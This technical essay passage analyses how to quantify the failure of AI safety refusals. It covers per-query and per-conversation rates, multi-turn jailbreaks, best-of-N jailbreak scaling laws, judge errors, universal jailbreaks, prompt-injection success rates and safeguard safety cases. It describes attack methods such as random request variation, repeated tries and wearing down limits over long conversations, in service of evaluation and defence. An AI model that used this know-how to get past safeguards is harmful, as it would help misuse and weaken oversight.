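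Wording raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. A user can express one request in many ways, and Zhao would treat these as different forms of the same demand. The failure probability for a request is then an average over its wordings:

θ for a request = sum over all wordings of (share of users who choose the wording) × (chance of a harmful answer to it)

Wording can matter a great deal. Sclar and colleagues, whom Zhao cites, found that changing a prompt's format but not its meaning changed one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The average success rate across wordings is the right quantity for honest users, because they don't pick a wording to make the model fail, as attackers do. Suppose a request has ten equally common wordings, nine of which never work while the tenth works half the time. The average is 5%, but an attacker who has found the tenth wording succeeds with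 probability 50% on every query. The success rate that matters for a risk model is somewhere between the average and the rate for the best wording, depending on how well the attacker searches.

Testers can reduce this problem by including adversarial wordings in the list, but they then have to decide how many. If half the prompts use a known jailbreak, the average depends partly on how well the developer has blocked that jailbreak, even if attackers no longer use it. Readers therefore need a clear description of the prompts to interpret a PFD per query.

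### What a conversation adds

An analyst can avoid some of these difficulties by counting each conversation as one demand. The safeguard fails on that demand if the model gives a harmful answer at any point in the conversation. If a person gets nine refusals and then a harmful answer in the same conversation, the analyst records one failure in one demand, whereas counting each query would give one failure in ten.

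A conversation is more than a series of separate queries because the model receives all the earlier messages, including its own replies, with each new one. Something the user claimed in the first message, or something the model agreed to in the third, can affect the tenth answer. Earlier turns may make the model more willing to help, or more cautious if a blunt first request has revealed what the user wants.

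In a new chat, the model starts without this history, including the earlier refusals, unless the product has a memory feature that carries information between chats. The attacker still remembers the earlier attempts, and the developer may keep records of the account. Anthropic, for instance, monitors and investigates use offline, which can connect conversations that the model processes separately. Treating each conversation as an independent demand is therefore accurate for the model but not for the attacker.

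For a conversation of m turns, let θ₁ be the chance of a harmful answer on the first turn, θ₂ the chance on the second turn if the model refused on the first, and so on. Then

PFD per conversation = 1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) … (1 − θₘ).

The formula does not assume that turns are independent, because each θ already takes the earlier refusals into account. Its weakness is that somebody has to measure all of the θs. Three conversations of five turns, each with a 1% chance on the first, can end very differently:

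| Chance of a harmful answer on each turn | PFD per conversation | RRF |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 4.9% | 20 |
| 1%, 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 1.9% | 52 |
| 1%, 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% | 28% | 3.6 |

A test that sends each prompt once in a fresh chat measures only θ₁, and would give all three rows an RRF of 100. The first row assumes that earlier attempts in a chat don't affect the chance of refusal. In the second, the model becomes more likely to refuse with each attempt, so the attacker would do better to start a new chat after each refusal. In the third, the model becomes less likely to refuse as the attempts continue.

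A conversation is an awkward unit because it has no fixed length. If θ is 1% on every turn, a conversation of 20 turns has a PFD of 18% and an RRF of 5.5. If the developer ends every chat after five turns, the PFD per conversation falls to 4.9% and the RRF rises to 20, but an attacker who opens four chats instead of one still has an 18% chance of success. A cap on length can be sensible if a model tends to give way over long conversations, but in this example it improves only the reported PFD and RRF. A published PFD per conversation should come with the number of turns the testers allowed.

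Zhao's requirements for reliability claims help here, although they come from customer service. In one example, a conversation about a disputed bill starts with a new request and ends with an adequate answer, a transfer to a person, the customer giving up, or a set limit on the interaction. The assessor must decide beforehand how to count each ending. For a refusal test, a harmful answer is clearly a failure. A conversation that reaches its limit after twenty refusals is a success for the safeguard in that test, but it gives little evidence of what would have happened on the twenty-first turn.

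An attacker who splits a request into steps, as the Frontier Model Forum describes, can also spread the steps over several conversations, so that no conversation contains a full answer.

### Multi-turn attacks and repeated single tries

If attacks that run over several turns succeed much more often than single queries, the conversation may be wearing down the safeguard, or the attacker may simply be getting more tries. Which explanation is right determines the unit an analyst needs. If the attacker is only getting more tries, a per-query θ and the number of tries describe the risk well enough, and multi-turn testing adds little.

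Comparing one conversation with one query can't separate these explanations. Suppose a single query succeeds 5% of the time and a ten-turn conversation 35% of the time. The conversation succeeds seven times as often, but ten independent single queries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so the attacker would do slightly better with ten fresh chats.

*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) makes the fairer comparison. It tests automated multi-turn attacks on versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, using harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. Once it allows for what an attacker learns from each refusal, it finds multi-turn attacks about as successful as repeated single-turn attacks. This supports the view that most of the multi-turn advantage comes from extra tries.

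The result may not hold for current models, which came out later and had different safety training. An automated attacker may also use a conversation less skilfully than a person would. Still, given this result, anyone who claims that long conversations are a separate weakness needs to show that a ten-turn conversation is more likely to succeed than ten separate tries.

### The units in developers' system cards

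Developers publish refusal results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Their 2026 cards use both units. Anthropic reports the harmless response rate per prompt, as in the table of models above, and the appropriate response rate per conversation, which is the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. For the multi-turn tests, policy experts write a description of a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. Anthropic gives numbers for both units in two subjects, here for Fable 5.1:

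| Subject | Unit | API | RRF on the API | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Query | 99.90% | 1,000 | 99.98% |
| Child safety | Conversation | 84% | 6 | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | Query | 99.30% | 143 | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | Conversation | 60% | 2.5 | 94% |

On the API, the choice of unit changes the RRF by a factor of 160 for child safety and 57 for self-harm. Extra tries alone are unlikely to explain differences this large. If every turn had the 0.1% failure chance of a single child-safety query, a conversation would need about 174 turns to reach a PFD of 16%. At the single-query failure rate for self-harm, it would need 73 turns to reach 40%.

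Part of the gap probably comes from models becoming more likely to comply as a conversation continues. Anthropic's reviewers observed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and sometimes helped before establishing the user's intent. They also found it somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor, Mythos 5, to framings that made a harmful request look legitimate. In the formula, θ was rising over the conversation.

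The rest may come from differences in what the two tests count. Anthropic grades each subject's conversations by a separate rubric and advises against comparing scores between subjects. The self-harm tests measure whether the model responds supportively as well as safely, so a failed conversation may involve poor support and no dangerous information. In child safety, Anthropic argues that some of the detail the model gave is already available in protective literature and would not help an offender. A risk analyst might therefore count fewer failures than the 16% suggests. The rates also have wide margins. For self-harm on the API, the margin is 14 percentage points either way, which puts the RRF anywhere from about 1.9 to 3.8. The single-query figure for child safety is uncertain too. With its margin of 0.15 points, the RRF could be as low as 400.

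Multi-turn tests are smaller because each conversation costs more to run and grade. Anthropic's new suite for influence operations (coordinated attempts to manipulate public opinion) has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Conversations in the same scenario share a persona and a goal, so their outcomes are probably somewhat correlated, and the 160 results contain less information than 160 independent ones would.

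Counting queries and counting conversations can also lead to different conclusions about whether a new model is safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a single-turn harmless rate slightly below that of Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. In multi-turn tests, Opus 5.5 did better in conversations about biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. For a risk model about biological weapons, the improvement in those conversations is more relevant than the small drop in the single-turn rate.

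Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 9 November 2026, about ten weeks after the 5.1 models came out. An analyst who uses any of the figures above therefore has to state which version Anthropic tested.

Anthropic (2026) reports results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, on election misuse, such as requests for false information about how to vote. The model responded safely to all 300 harmful single-turn requests. In multi-turn tests, it behaved appropriately throughout 99% of conversations on the API and 98% on claude.ai, up from 93% and 87% for Haiku 4.5. The estimated PFD is zero per query, although 300 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%, and 0.01 to 0.02 per conversation. The two estimates are closer here than for self-harm.

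Anthropic uses another unit, the run, when Haiku 5.5 works as an agent that writes and runs code. Testers gave the model 61 harmful coding requests and ran each ten times. It refused in 84.3% of the runs, compared with 66.6% for Haiku 4.5 and 81.0% for the larger Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5's rate gives an RRF of about 6 per run. The average doesn't show whether the model fails by chance on every request or consistently on a few. Ten runs per request are enough to tell roughly, if the developer publishes the results for each request.

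OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for an October update of two models, also separates the units. It has one section on challenging prompts, another on jailbreaks and a third on multi-turn jailbreaks. A reader who quotes a refusal rate from such a card has to check which section it came from.

Anthropic already publishes the chance that a prompt injection attack succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. Within 15 attempts, the chance of success was 83.2% for Haiku 4.5, 7.1% for Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% for Opus 5.5. The attacker in these tests is a third party, not the user, so the numbers don't measure refusals. But the same format would suit refusal tests because it includes the number of attempts, which a rate per query or per conversation leaves out.

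## How attack success grows with repeated tries

A success rate reported for a stated number of attempts, like Anthropic's figures for 1, 10 and 15 prompt injections, applies only to the numbers tested. If an attacker might make 500 tries, an analyst has to extrapolate. For a single request, this takes one line of arithmetic. For a set of requests, the result depends on how much more easily some succeed than others, and researchers disagree about how to extrapolate in that case.

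### One request

The earlier figure of 63%, for 100 tries at θ = 0.01, is one case of a general formula. If an attacker makes N independent tries at one harmful request, each with the same chance θ of success, all N fail with probability (1 − θ)^N, so

chance of success within N tries = 1 − (1 − θ)^N

While Nθ is far below 1, the chance of at least one success in N tries is close to Nθ. Ten times as many tries then bring nearly ten times the chance of success, and the RRF drops to about a tenth. The curve flattens as Nθ grows. For small θ, the chance reaches about 63% at N = 1/θ and 95% at N = 3/θ. A request with θ = 0.001 takes 693 tries to reach a 50% chance and about 3,000 to reach 95%. Each further try multiplies the chance that the attacker has not yet succeeded by 1 − θ, so that chance falls exponentially.

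The formula also covers an attacker who rewords the request every time, if each wording is a fresh random draw from the same pool. θ is then the average success probability over the pool. Resending one wording can give a different result. Suppose one wording in ten always works and the other nine never do, so that θ = 0.1. Ten fresh draws succeed with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Picking one wording at random and sending it ten times succeeds with probability 10%, because the ten tries all succeed or all fail.

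### Many requests

A test normally uses many requests, and the natural summary is the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of requests that the model answers at least once within N tries. Its expected value is the mean of the single-request chances:

ASR@N = 1 − mean of (1 − θ)^N over all requests

Averaging θ across requests before applying the single-request formula gives the wrong result. Take two requests, one with θ = 0.02 and one that the model never answers. Their mean θ is 0.01, which would give a success rate of 63% after 100 tries and nearly 100% after 1,000. The correct rate after 100 tries is half of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 43%, and it stays below 50% however many tries are made.

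When θ varies across requests and N is more than 1, ASR@N is lower than it would be if every request had the mean θ, because (1 − θ)^N curves upward in θ. Its mean across the requests is therefore larger than its value at the mean θ. An analyst who knows only the mean can use 1 − (1 − mean θ)^N as a ceiling on ASR@N, as long as the tries are independent and the attacker does not improve.

The true rate can lie far below the ceiling. As an illustration, let θ vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(0.4, 40) has a mean of 0.4/40.4, or about 1%. Nearly a third of its requests have a θ below 0.1%, and about one in eight have a θ below 0.01%. At the other end, about one in six have a θ above 2%. The share of requests still unanswered after N tries is a product of N fractions:

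40/40.4 × 41/41.4 × 42/42.4 × …

The table compares this invented set with one in which θ is exactly 1% for every request.

| Tries (N) | ASR@N, θ from Beta(0.4, 40) | RRF | ASR@N, θ = 1% for all | RRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 101 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 10 | 8.6% | 11.6 | 9.6% | 10.5 |
| 100 | 39.5% | 2.5 | 63.4% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 72.9% | 1.4 | over 99.99% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 89.1% | 1.1 | 100% | 1.0 |

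Sending each request once can't distinguish the two sets, and ten tries barely separate them. After 1,000 tries per request, the model has answered nearly every request in the second set, while more than a quarter of the first set remains unanswered.

Each request in the first set keeps the same θ throughout, but the easy ones drop out early, which leaves mostly those with a very small θ. After 100 refusals, the chance that the next try works for a request from this set is 0.4/140.4, or 0.28%. After 1,000 refusals it is 0.04%. In the second set it stays at 1% after any number of refusals.

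### The best-of-N measurements of 2024

The best-known data on large numbers of tries come from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and sent each one in randomly varied forms until the model gave a harmful answer or the count reached 10,000. An automatic classifier judged the answers, and people reviewed every answer it flagged. The models have long since been replaced, so the figures are history. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet they were:

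| Tries at each request | Attack success rate | RRF |
|---|---|---|
| 1, unaltered | 0.6% | 167 |
| Up to 100, varied | 41% | 2.4 |
| Up to 10,000, varied | 78% | 1.3 |

The first row is not directly comparable with the others because it involves no variation. Its 0.6% success rate also rests on a single harmful answer among 159 requests, and a second would have halved the RRF. Fitting a curve to the varied tries gives a success rate of about 3% for one varied try, an RRF of roughly 31. This estimate is a better baseline for judging the effect of retrying alone, although it was not measured directly.

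Varying the requests accounted for much of the success. Hughes and colleagues also repeatedly sent unaltered requests to three models, up to 500 times each. The varied tries succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests, depending on the model. When the researchers sent a successful version of a request again, it worked only about 20% of the time. A typical success therefore depended on both a wording that raised θ and chance.

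Success rates would probably be lower under a threat model about serious harm. The reviewers counted any information relevant to the harmful request as a success, even if it was incomplete, because small pieces can still help someone.

### What the power law says

For most models, the results lay close to the curve

−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b)

where log is the natural logarithm and a and b are positive numbers fitted to each model. Descriptions of this result as "power-law scaling" invite a misreading, because the success rate itself does not grow as a power of N. Sonnet's rate rose by a factor of 1.9, from 41% to 78%, when the number of tries rose a hundredfold. If it grew as a power of N, the next hundredfold increase would take it to 148%. It is −log(ASR) that falls as a power of N. As it approaches zero, the success rate approaches 100% ever more slowly.

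In process safety terms, the law is that log(RRF) falls as a power of the number of tries, N, because the RRF is 1/ASR and log(RRF) therefore equals −log(ASR). Multiplying N by 2^(1/b) halves log(RRF), which is the same as taking the square root of the RRF.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, fitted a = 3.436 and b = 0.312 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With that b, the RRF drops to its square root each time the number of tries grows about ninefold. It is 31 for one varied try, 5.6 at about 9 tries, 2.4 at about 85 and 1.5 at about 780. A model with a smaller b keeps more of its first-try protection as tries increase. Each square-root drop takes a 15-fold increase in tries for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with b = 0.256, and a fourfold increase for GPT-4o mini, with b = 0.492.

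The law fits well but not exactly. For Sonnet it gives 44% at 100 tries and 82% at 10,000, each 3 or 4 percentage points above the measured rate. Hughes and colleagues also fitted the law to the first 1,000 tries and used it to predict the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The forecasts were accurate for models that ended with low success rates but consistently too low for models that ended with high ones, so a safety estimate based on them would understate the risk for the most vulnerable models.

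### How a power law comes out of exponentials

Schaeffer and colleagues found this result puzzling because, on each request, the chance that all N tries fail should fall exponentially with N, which is much faster than any power law. When they plotted the 159 requests separately, the chance did fall exponentially on each one, for every model. Only the average over requests followed the slower power law.

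Their explanation is that θ varies across requests and is close to zero for many of them. After N tries, the attacker has very probably succeeded on requests with θ well above 1/N and very probably failed on those with θ well below it, so the share still unanswered is roughly the share with θ below 1/N. The Beta example fits this rule. About 31% of its requests have a θ below 0.1%, and 27% remain unanswered after 1,000 tries. About 12% have a θ below 0.01%, and 11% remain unanswered after 10,000 tries.

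The shape of the distribution near zero thus determines the shape of the curve at large N. If the share of requests with θ below x is proportional to x^b for small x, the unanswered share falls as N^(−b) at large N. There, −log(ASR) nearly equals the unanswered share, so it follows the same law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this, and also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law at large N requires such a tail. A Beta distribution has such a tail, with b equal to its first parameter (0.4 in the example).

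If θ is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1%, b is 1, and the hard requests are answered much sooner. If it is spread evenly between 0.5% and 1.5%, no request has a θ near zero, and the unanswered share falls exponentially.

Meta's Llama 3 8B showed the second pattern, with the attack's success rate rising faster than any power law allows. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the absence of a tail, since the attack succeeded on every request within the 10,000 tries. Hughes and colleagues reported a 94% success rate for a Llama model of that size, after reviewers had rejected some of the classifier's verdicts. Both figures are compatible with the explanation, but they show how much the measured success rate after many tries depends on who judges the answers.

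Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the theory outside safety, using data on 128 mathematics problems with 10,000 independent attempts at each by a family of small models called Pythia. The same law held, with b between 0.19 and 0.37. The jailbreak data give less precise estimates of θ because those tries stopped at the first success. A request that first succeeded on the 20th try could have a θ of 5%, or a θ of 1% and an early success by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this secondary, but it probably explains why two ways of estimating b agreed less well for the jailbreaks than for the mathematics.

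They also offer two guesses about why such tails exist, and both affect how widely a published b applies. The first is that people who design benchmarks choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and the second is that researchers are more likely to pursue data that show a striking pattern. If the first guess is right, b describes the list of requests as much as the model. An analyst could not then apply a b from a general benchmark to requests about one kind of weapon, where the spread of θ may be quite different.

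Limited testing makes the tail hard to measure. If a tester makes 100 tries at each request, a request with a θ of 0.1% and a request with a θ of 0.001% will usually both show no success. The tester can count the requests with no success but can't tell how hard each one is. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution of θ to the data, including the number of requests with no success, and compute ASR@N from it. On artificial data with a known b, the error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the success rates. SABER, an estimator from 2026, also fits a distribution of θ.

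### The claim that strong attacks bring back exponential growth

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, tested open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, with and without published jailbreak attacks. Without an attack, the success rate followed the power law. With a strong attack, the unanswered share of requests fell exponentially with the number of tries on models such as Llama 3 8B. On a stronger GPT model from OpenAI, the power law held even under attack.

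They describe both cases with one formula:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

where C, ν (which plays the part of b) and μ are constants. The constant μ depends on the hardest requests. If some have a θ as close to zero as one likes, μ is 0 and the power law remains. If even the hardest has a θ above some minimum, μ is positive, and the exponential term eventually takes over. For Llama 3.2 3B under attack, the probability of a safe answer topped out at about 0.9, which puts the minimum θ at about 0.1. Halder and colleagues derive the same two regimes from a model in the physics of disordered magnets, with the attack in the role of an external magnetic field.

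A small minimum chance of success per try can go unnoticed in a short test. In the Beta example, adding a 0.1% chance of success to every try at every request raises the success rate at 10 tries only from 8.6% to 9.5%, a difference few tests could detect. At 1,000 tries the rate rises from 73% to 90%, and at 10,000 from 89% to practically 100%. If Halder and colleagues are right, an analyst who fits a power law to a short test of a strong attack will underestimate the success rate at large N, and the error will grow suddenly after N passes 1/μ.

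Their evidence for the exponential regime comes only from mid-sized open models, and all the attack strings they tested were written to work on any request. They note that strings tailored to a particular model could be more effective. They did not examine additional defences such as filters.

### The claim that the exponent never settles

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and the crossover. In Biroli's model, each request has a barrier that a harmful answer must cross, and θ shrinks exponentially with the barrier's height. The heights follow a bell curve across requests. Very small values of θ are therefore rarer than in a power-law tail, and the exponent rises roughly with the logarithm of N.

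Biroli tested this on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 harmful requests. Two Qwen models were tested with up to 10,000 varied tries per request. On the larger one, the exponent measured on the unanswered share was 0.33 at 30 tries, 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. The law of Hughes and colleagues, fitted to the first 100 tries, gave an exponent that stayed between 0.13 and 0.28.

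A rising exponent at small N does not by itself refute the power law. The Beta example has an exact power-law tail with b = 0.4, but the exponent of −log(ASR) between successive rows of its table is 0.27, 0.42, 0.47 and 0.44. A line through the first two rows would predict a success rate of 69% at 10,000 tries instead of the correct 89%. Stronger evidence against the power law is that Biroli's exponent was still rising at 3,000 tries, long after the fitted law had levelled off.

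Biroli also compared three methods of using the first 100 tries to predict the share of requests still unanswered after up to 10,000. A power law was typically off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and on how strictly the answers were judged. A Beta distribution was off by a factor of 1.2 to 2, and Biroli's own model by at most about 1.2. Because the true exponent rose, the power law overestimated the unanswered share and so again understated the attacker's chances.

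Biroli has a simpler explanation for the crossover than a minimum θ in the model, which is that any finite test set contains a hardest request. Once the attacker has succeeded on all the others, the unanswered share depends on that request alone, and for a single request it always falls exponentially with the number of tries. Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests, and each followed the general curve until only its hardest request mattered, which happened later in larger subsets. If the models themselves had a minimum θ, the crossover should stay in roughly the same place as the set grows.

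The subsets are good evidence about Biroli's data, and Biroli claims only that the crossover is "consistent with" this effect. The subsets do not settle what caused the crossover that Halder and colleagues found, which came from strong attacks. Biroli's main results come from random variation, and the paper excludes attacks that search step by step for a better prompt. A strong attack could well keep θ above some positive minimum for every request, even if random variation does not.

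If the minimum is real, an attacker with enough tries will also get answers to harmful requests that nobody tested. If it comes from the size of the test set, some untested requests may be harder, and the same attack would take far longer on them. A tester can check which is true by adding requests and seeing whether the break moves.

### Errors by the judge

An automatic judge can create a false minimum. If it wrongly labels 0.1% of refusals as harmful answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to have θ = 0.001 on every request. The measured success rate will be 63% after 1,000 tries and nearly 100% after 10,000. The same error is negligible in a test with one try per request.

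Biroli used two automatic judges to score the same answers from the smaller Qwen model. One flagged 4.4% of them as harmful, and the other flagged 0.3%. A person then read 500 of the answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. About 14% of the answers flagged by the lenient judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the strict one. On the 20 hardest requests, the person read 97 answers that only the lenient judge had flagged, and found 2 of them harmful. The crossover at around 100 tries under the lenient judge was therefore largely due to that judge's mistakes. Under the strict judge, Biroli's model predicts a crossover at about 20,000 tries, beyond the end of the experiment.

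The same problem could affect any study that counts successes automatically over many tries, including that of Halder and colleagues, who used a small language model as the judge. They did find that this judge gave lower success rates than an older method, which counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Hughes and colleagues avoided most false positives by having people review the flagged answers. But if a test stops when the classifier flags a success, and reviewers later find that the success was false, there is no data on the remaining tries. Hughes and colleagues blame this missing data for the plateaus in some of their curves, which wrongly suggest a limit to the attack.

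### Which requests determine the RRF

The disputes of 2026 are about the hardest requests, which matter when the success rate is already high and the safeguard provides little protection. In the Beta example, a success rate of 100% instead of 89% at 10,000 tries lowers the RRF from 1.1 to 1.0, and no safety case would depend on that difference.

An RRF of 10 or more requires a success rate of at most 10%, and at that level the easiest requests dominate. In the Beta example, the one request in six with a θ above 2% accounts for about 60% of the successes on a first try. The tail near zero contributes almost nothing. As long as N times the mean θ is below about 0.1, the power law's critics and defenders would give nearly the same answer, and so would the ceiling for equal requests:

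RRF ≈ 1 / (N × mean θ)

If attackers make 100 tries, the mean θ would need to be about 0.1% for the RRF to stay near 10. Real attackers may or may not make that many.

Hard requests do matter when a threat model contains only a few requests. For someone who wants one particular piece of help, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by that request's θ. ASR@N over a broad benchmark describes an attacker who picks a request at random from the list, which is rarely the attacker in a weapons risk model. The benchmark figure overstates the risk if the requests that would really help are hard, and understates it if they are easy.

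Biroli's problem appears after fewer tries when the list of relevant requests is short, because repeated tries reach the hardest of 20 requests sooner than the hardest of 400. A power law fitted to so few requests would mostly reflect which ones the tester happened to include. For a list that short, an estimate of θ for each request, reported with the number of tries behind it, is more informative than a single fitted exponent.

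## Counting each attacker as a demand

When an attacker's whole campaign counts as one demand, the safeguard fails if the attacker gets the help needed to cause the harm, however many queries, conversations or accounts that takes. Risk models require the probability of failure per attacker, but this is the hardest probability to measure because it depends on the attackers as much as on the model.

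### Averaging over different attackers

Attackers differ in skill, which changes the chance θ that one of their tries works, and in try budget N, the number of tries they are able and willing to make. Their goals differ in K, the number of harmful answers they need. If an analyst sorts attackers into types by these quantities, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for a campaign is

PFD per campaign = sum over all types of (share of attackers of that type) × (chance that an attacker of that type gets all K answers)

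Zhao argues that any software's failure probability is specific to a particular kind of user. Attackers differ even more than ordinary users do, because some are much better at searching for faults.

In an invented group of 100 attackers, every try has θ = 0.1%. Ninety of the attackers stop after 10 tries, nine stop after 100, and one makes 10,000.

| Attackers | Tries each | Expected successes, one answer needed | Expected successes, ten answers needed |
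|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0.90 | practically 0 |
| 9 | 100 | 0.86 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| All 100 | | 2.75 (RRF 36) | 0.54 (RRF 185) |

The one persistent attacker accounts for more than a third of the successes when one answer is enough, and for nearly all of them when the goal takes ten. Attackers in this group make 118 tries on average. Putting that average into the formula for a single request gives a PFD of 11%, which is four times too high, so the analyst needs to know how the number of tries varies between attackers, and especially how many attackers make a very large number.

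Skill and persistence probably go together, since people who know more about jailbreaks have more things to try. If the persistent attacker in the table had a θ of 1%, ten answers would be almost certain, and the PFD for that goal would nearly double.

### One answer or many

The number of answers needed can matter more than the refusal rate. Suppose an attacker asks for one answer at a time and moves on to the next request as soon as a try works. If every try has the same independent chance θ, the attacker succeeds when at least K of the N tries work. For θ = 1%:

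| Answers needed (K) | PFD with 100 tries | PFD with 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.34% | 97% |
| 10 | about 1 in 13 million | 54% |

Against an attacker who gets 100 tries, the same safeguard has a risk reduction factor (RRF) of 1.6 if the attacker needs one answer and about 13 million if they need ten. The second figure is not credible, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from earlier requests.

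An attacker who finds a jailbreak that works on all ten requests gets all ten answers with little more effort than getting one. If one attacker in 100 finds such a method, the PFD for ten answers is at least 1% and the RRF at most 100. For harms that need many answers, the PFD per campaign therefore comes close to the chance that the attacker finds or obtains a universal jailbreak. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define this in *Constitutional Classifiers* as a strategy that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed answers. They argue that amateurs need a universal jailbreak because amateurs cannot check scientific claims, have questions about many steps, and gain little from general knowledge.

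Sharma and colleagues also offer a simple model of a process whose steps must all succeed. An amateur completes each step with probability 95% given full detail from the AI, and 50% given half the detail. An unguarded AI always gives full detail. For the guarded AI, they assume full detail on 60% of questions, the best result any participant achieved in a red-teaming exercise, and half the detail on the rest. The chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77%.

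| Steps | Success with unguarded model | Success with guarded model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 8 times |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000 times |

The last column comes from multiplying the average chances. Sharma and colleagues simulate the process and get a median reduction of about 100,000-fold for 50 steps. They call the model illustrative and list its weaknesses, including that real novices can ask follow-up questions and recover from mistakes. The model also leaves out anyone who finds a universal jailbreak. If 1% of attackers did, the reduction for 50 steps would be at most about 100-fold.

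### From red-team hours to yearly risk

People who work for weeks towards a harmful goal do not count their tries, so analysts may find it easier to estimate how long they would persist. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues from Redwood Research, MATS, MIT and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), therefore measures each attacker's budget in time. Its hypothetical developer wants to show that an assistant with safeguards does not raise expected harm above a threshold. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as a way to decide what safeguard results a given level of risk requires.

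The demand in this safety case is a misuse attempt, in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one specified route. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. People who send a harmful query out of curiosity or lose interest after a weekend do not count as demands. This definition excludes most of the harmful queries in a log and avoids the problem of deciding which of them belong together.

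The developer asks specialists to write a set of harmful requests that represents the route. Members of a red team then try to get each request answered, and a grader compares every answer with what the unguarded model would give. Each red teamer's results form a curve that plots time spent evading safeguards against the number of requests fulfilled. Clymer and colleagues write E(r) for the time it takes to evade the safeguards on r requests, and treat it as a random variable because red teamers differ. E(r) keeps rising if each request needs a new trick, but with a universal jailbreak it rises only until the attacker finds the method and is nearly flat afterwards.

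Specialists also estimate how long attackers would keep going. Clymer and colleagues call this the willingness-to-pay distribution, although it is measured in time. The last input is the time-cost curve, which gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after a given time. The specialists draw one curve, p_none, for a world without the assistant and another, p_pre, for a world with the unguarded assistant.

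The red-team results then shift the second curve. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and would get through two a day with an unguarded assistant, which takes 50 days. If evading the safeguards costs another 30 days over those 100 requests, the novice reaches the same point on day 80. The chance of success on day 80 with safeguards therefore equals the chance on day 50 without them. In general, for Q requests a day,

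p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

and the yearly risk with safeguards is

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the average damage from a successful one, and f(t) the willingness-to-pay distribution. The integral averages the chance of success over attackers who persist for different lengths of time. Subtracting the risk without the assistant gives the uplift, the part of the risk for which the assistant is responsible.

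In an invented example, evasion doubles the time every stage takes, so the chance after six months with safeguards equals the chance after three months without them.

| Time the attacker will invest | Share of attackers | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
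| 6 months | 20% | 3% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | | 0.9% | 8.0% | 3.45% |

With ten attempts a year, the expected number of successes is 0.09 without the assistant, 0.8 with the unguarded assistant and about 0.35 with the guarded one. The uplift from the guarded assistant is about 0.26 successes a year, or one every four years.

The printed equation for the risk without an assistant appears to mistakenly use p_pre, the success curve for the unguarded assistant, instead of p_none. In the example, the printed version gives an uplift of −0.46 successes a year. Safeguards can only lower p_pre, so a developer who followed the equation literally would never find a positive uplift and would pass any threshold. The definitions and the rest of the argument make the intended curve clear enough, but anyone who copies the formulas should correct this one.

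Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and concede that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. For instance, they assume that novices would make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. The two-week minimum limits the method most. They acknowledge that the case is hard to make when an attacker can do serious damage with a few answers.

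### Bans as lost time

A refusal delays an attacker by a few seconds, whereas a closed account may delay them by days, so the estimate should include bans. But testing bans together with everything else causes trouble, because red teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks and their results become erratic.

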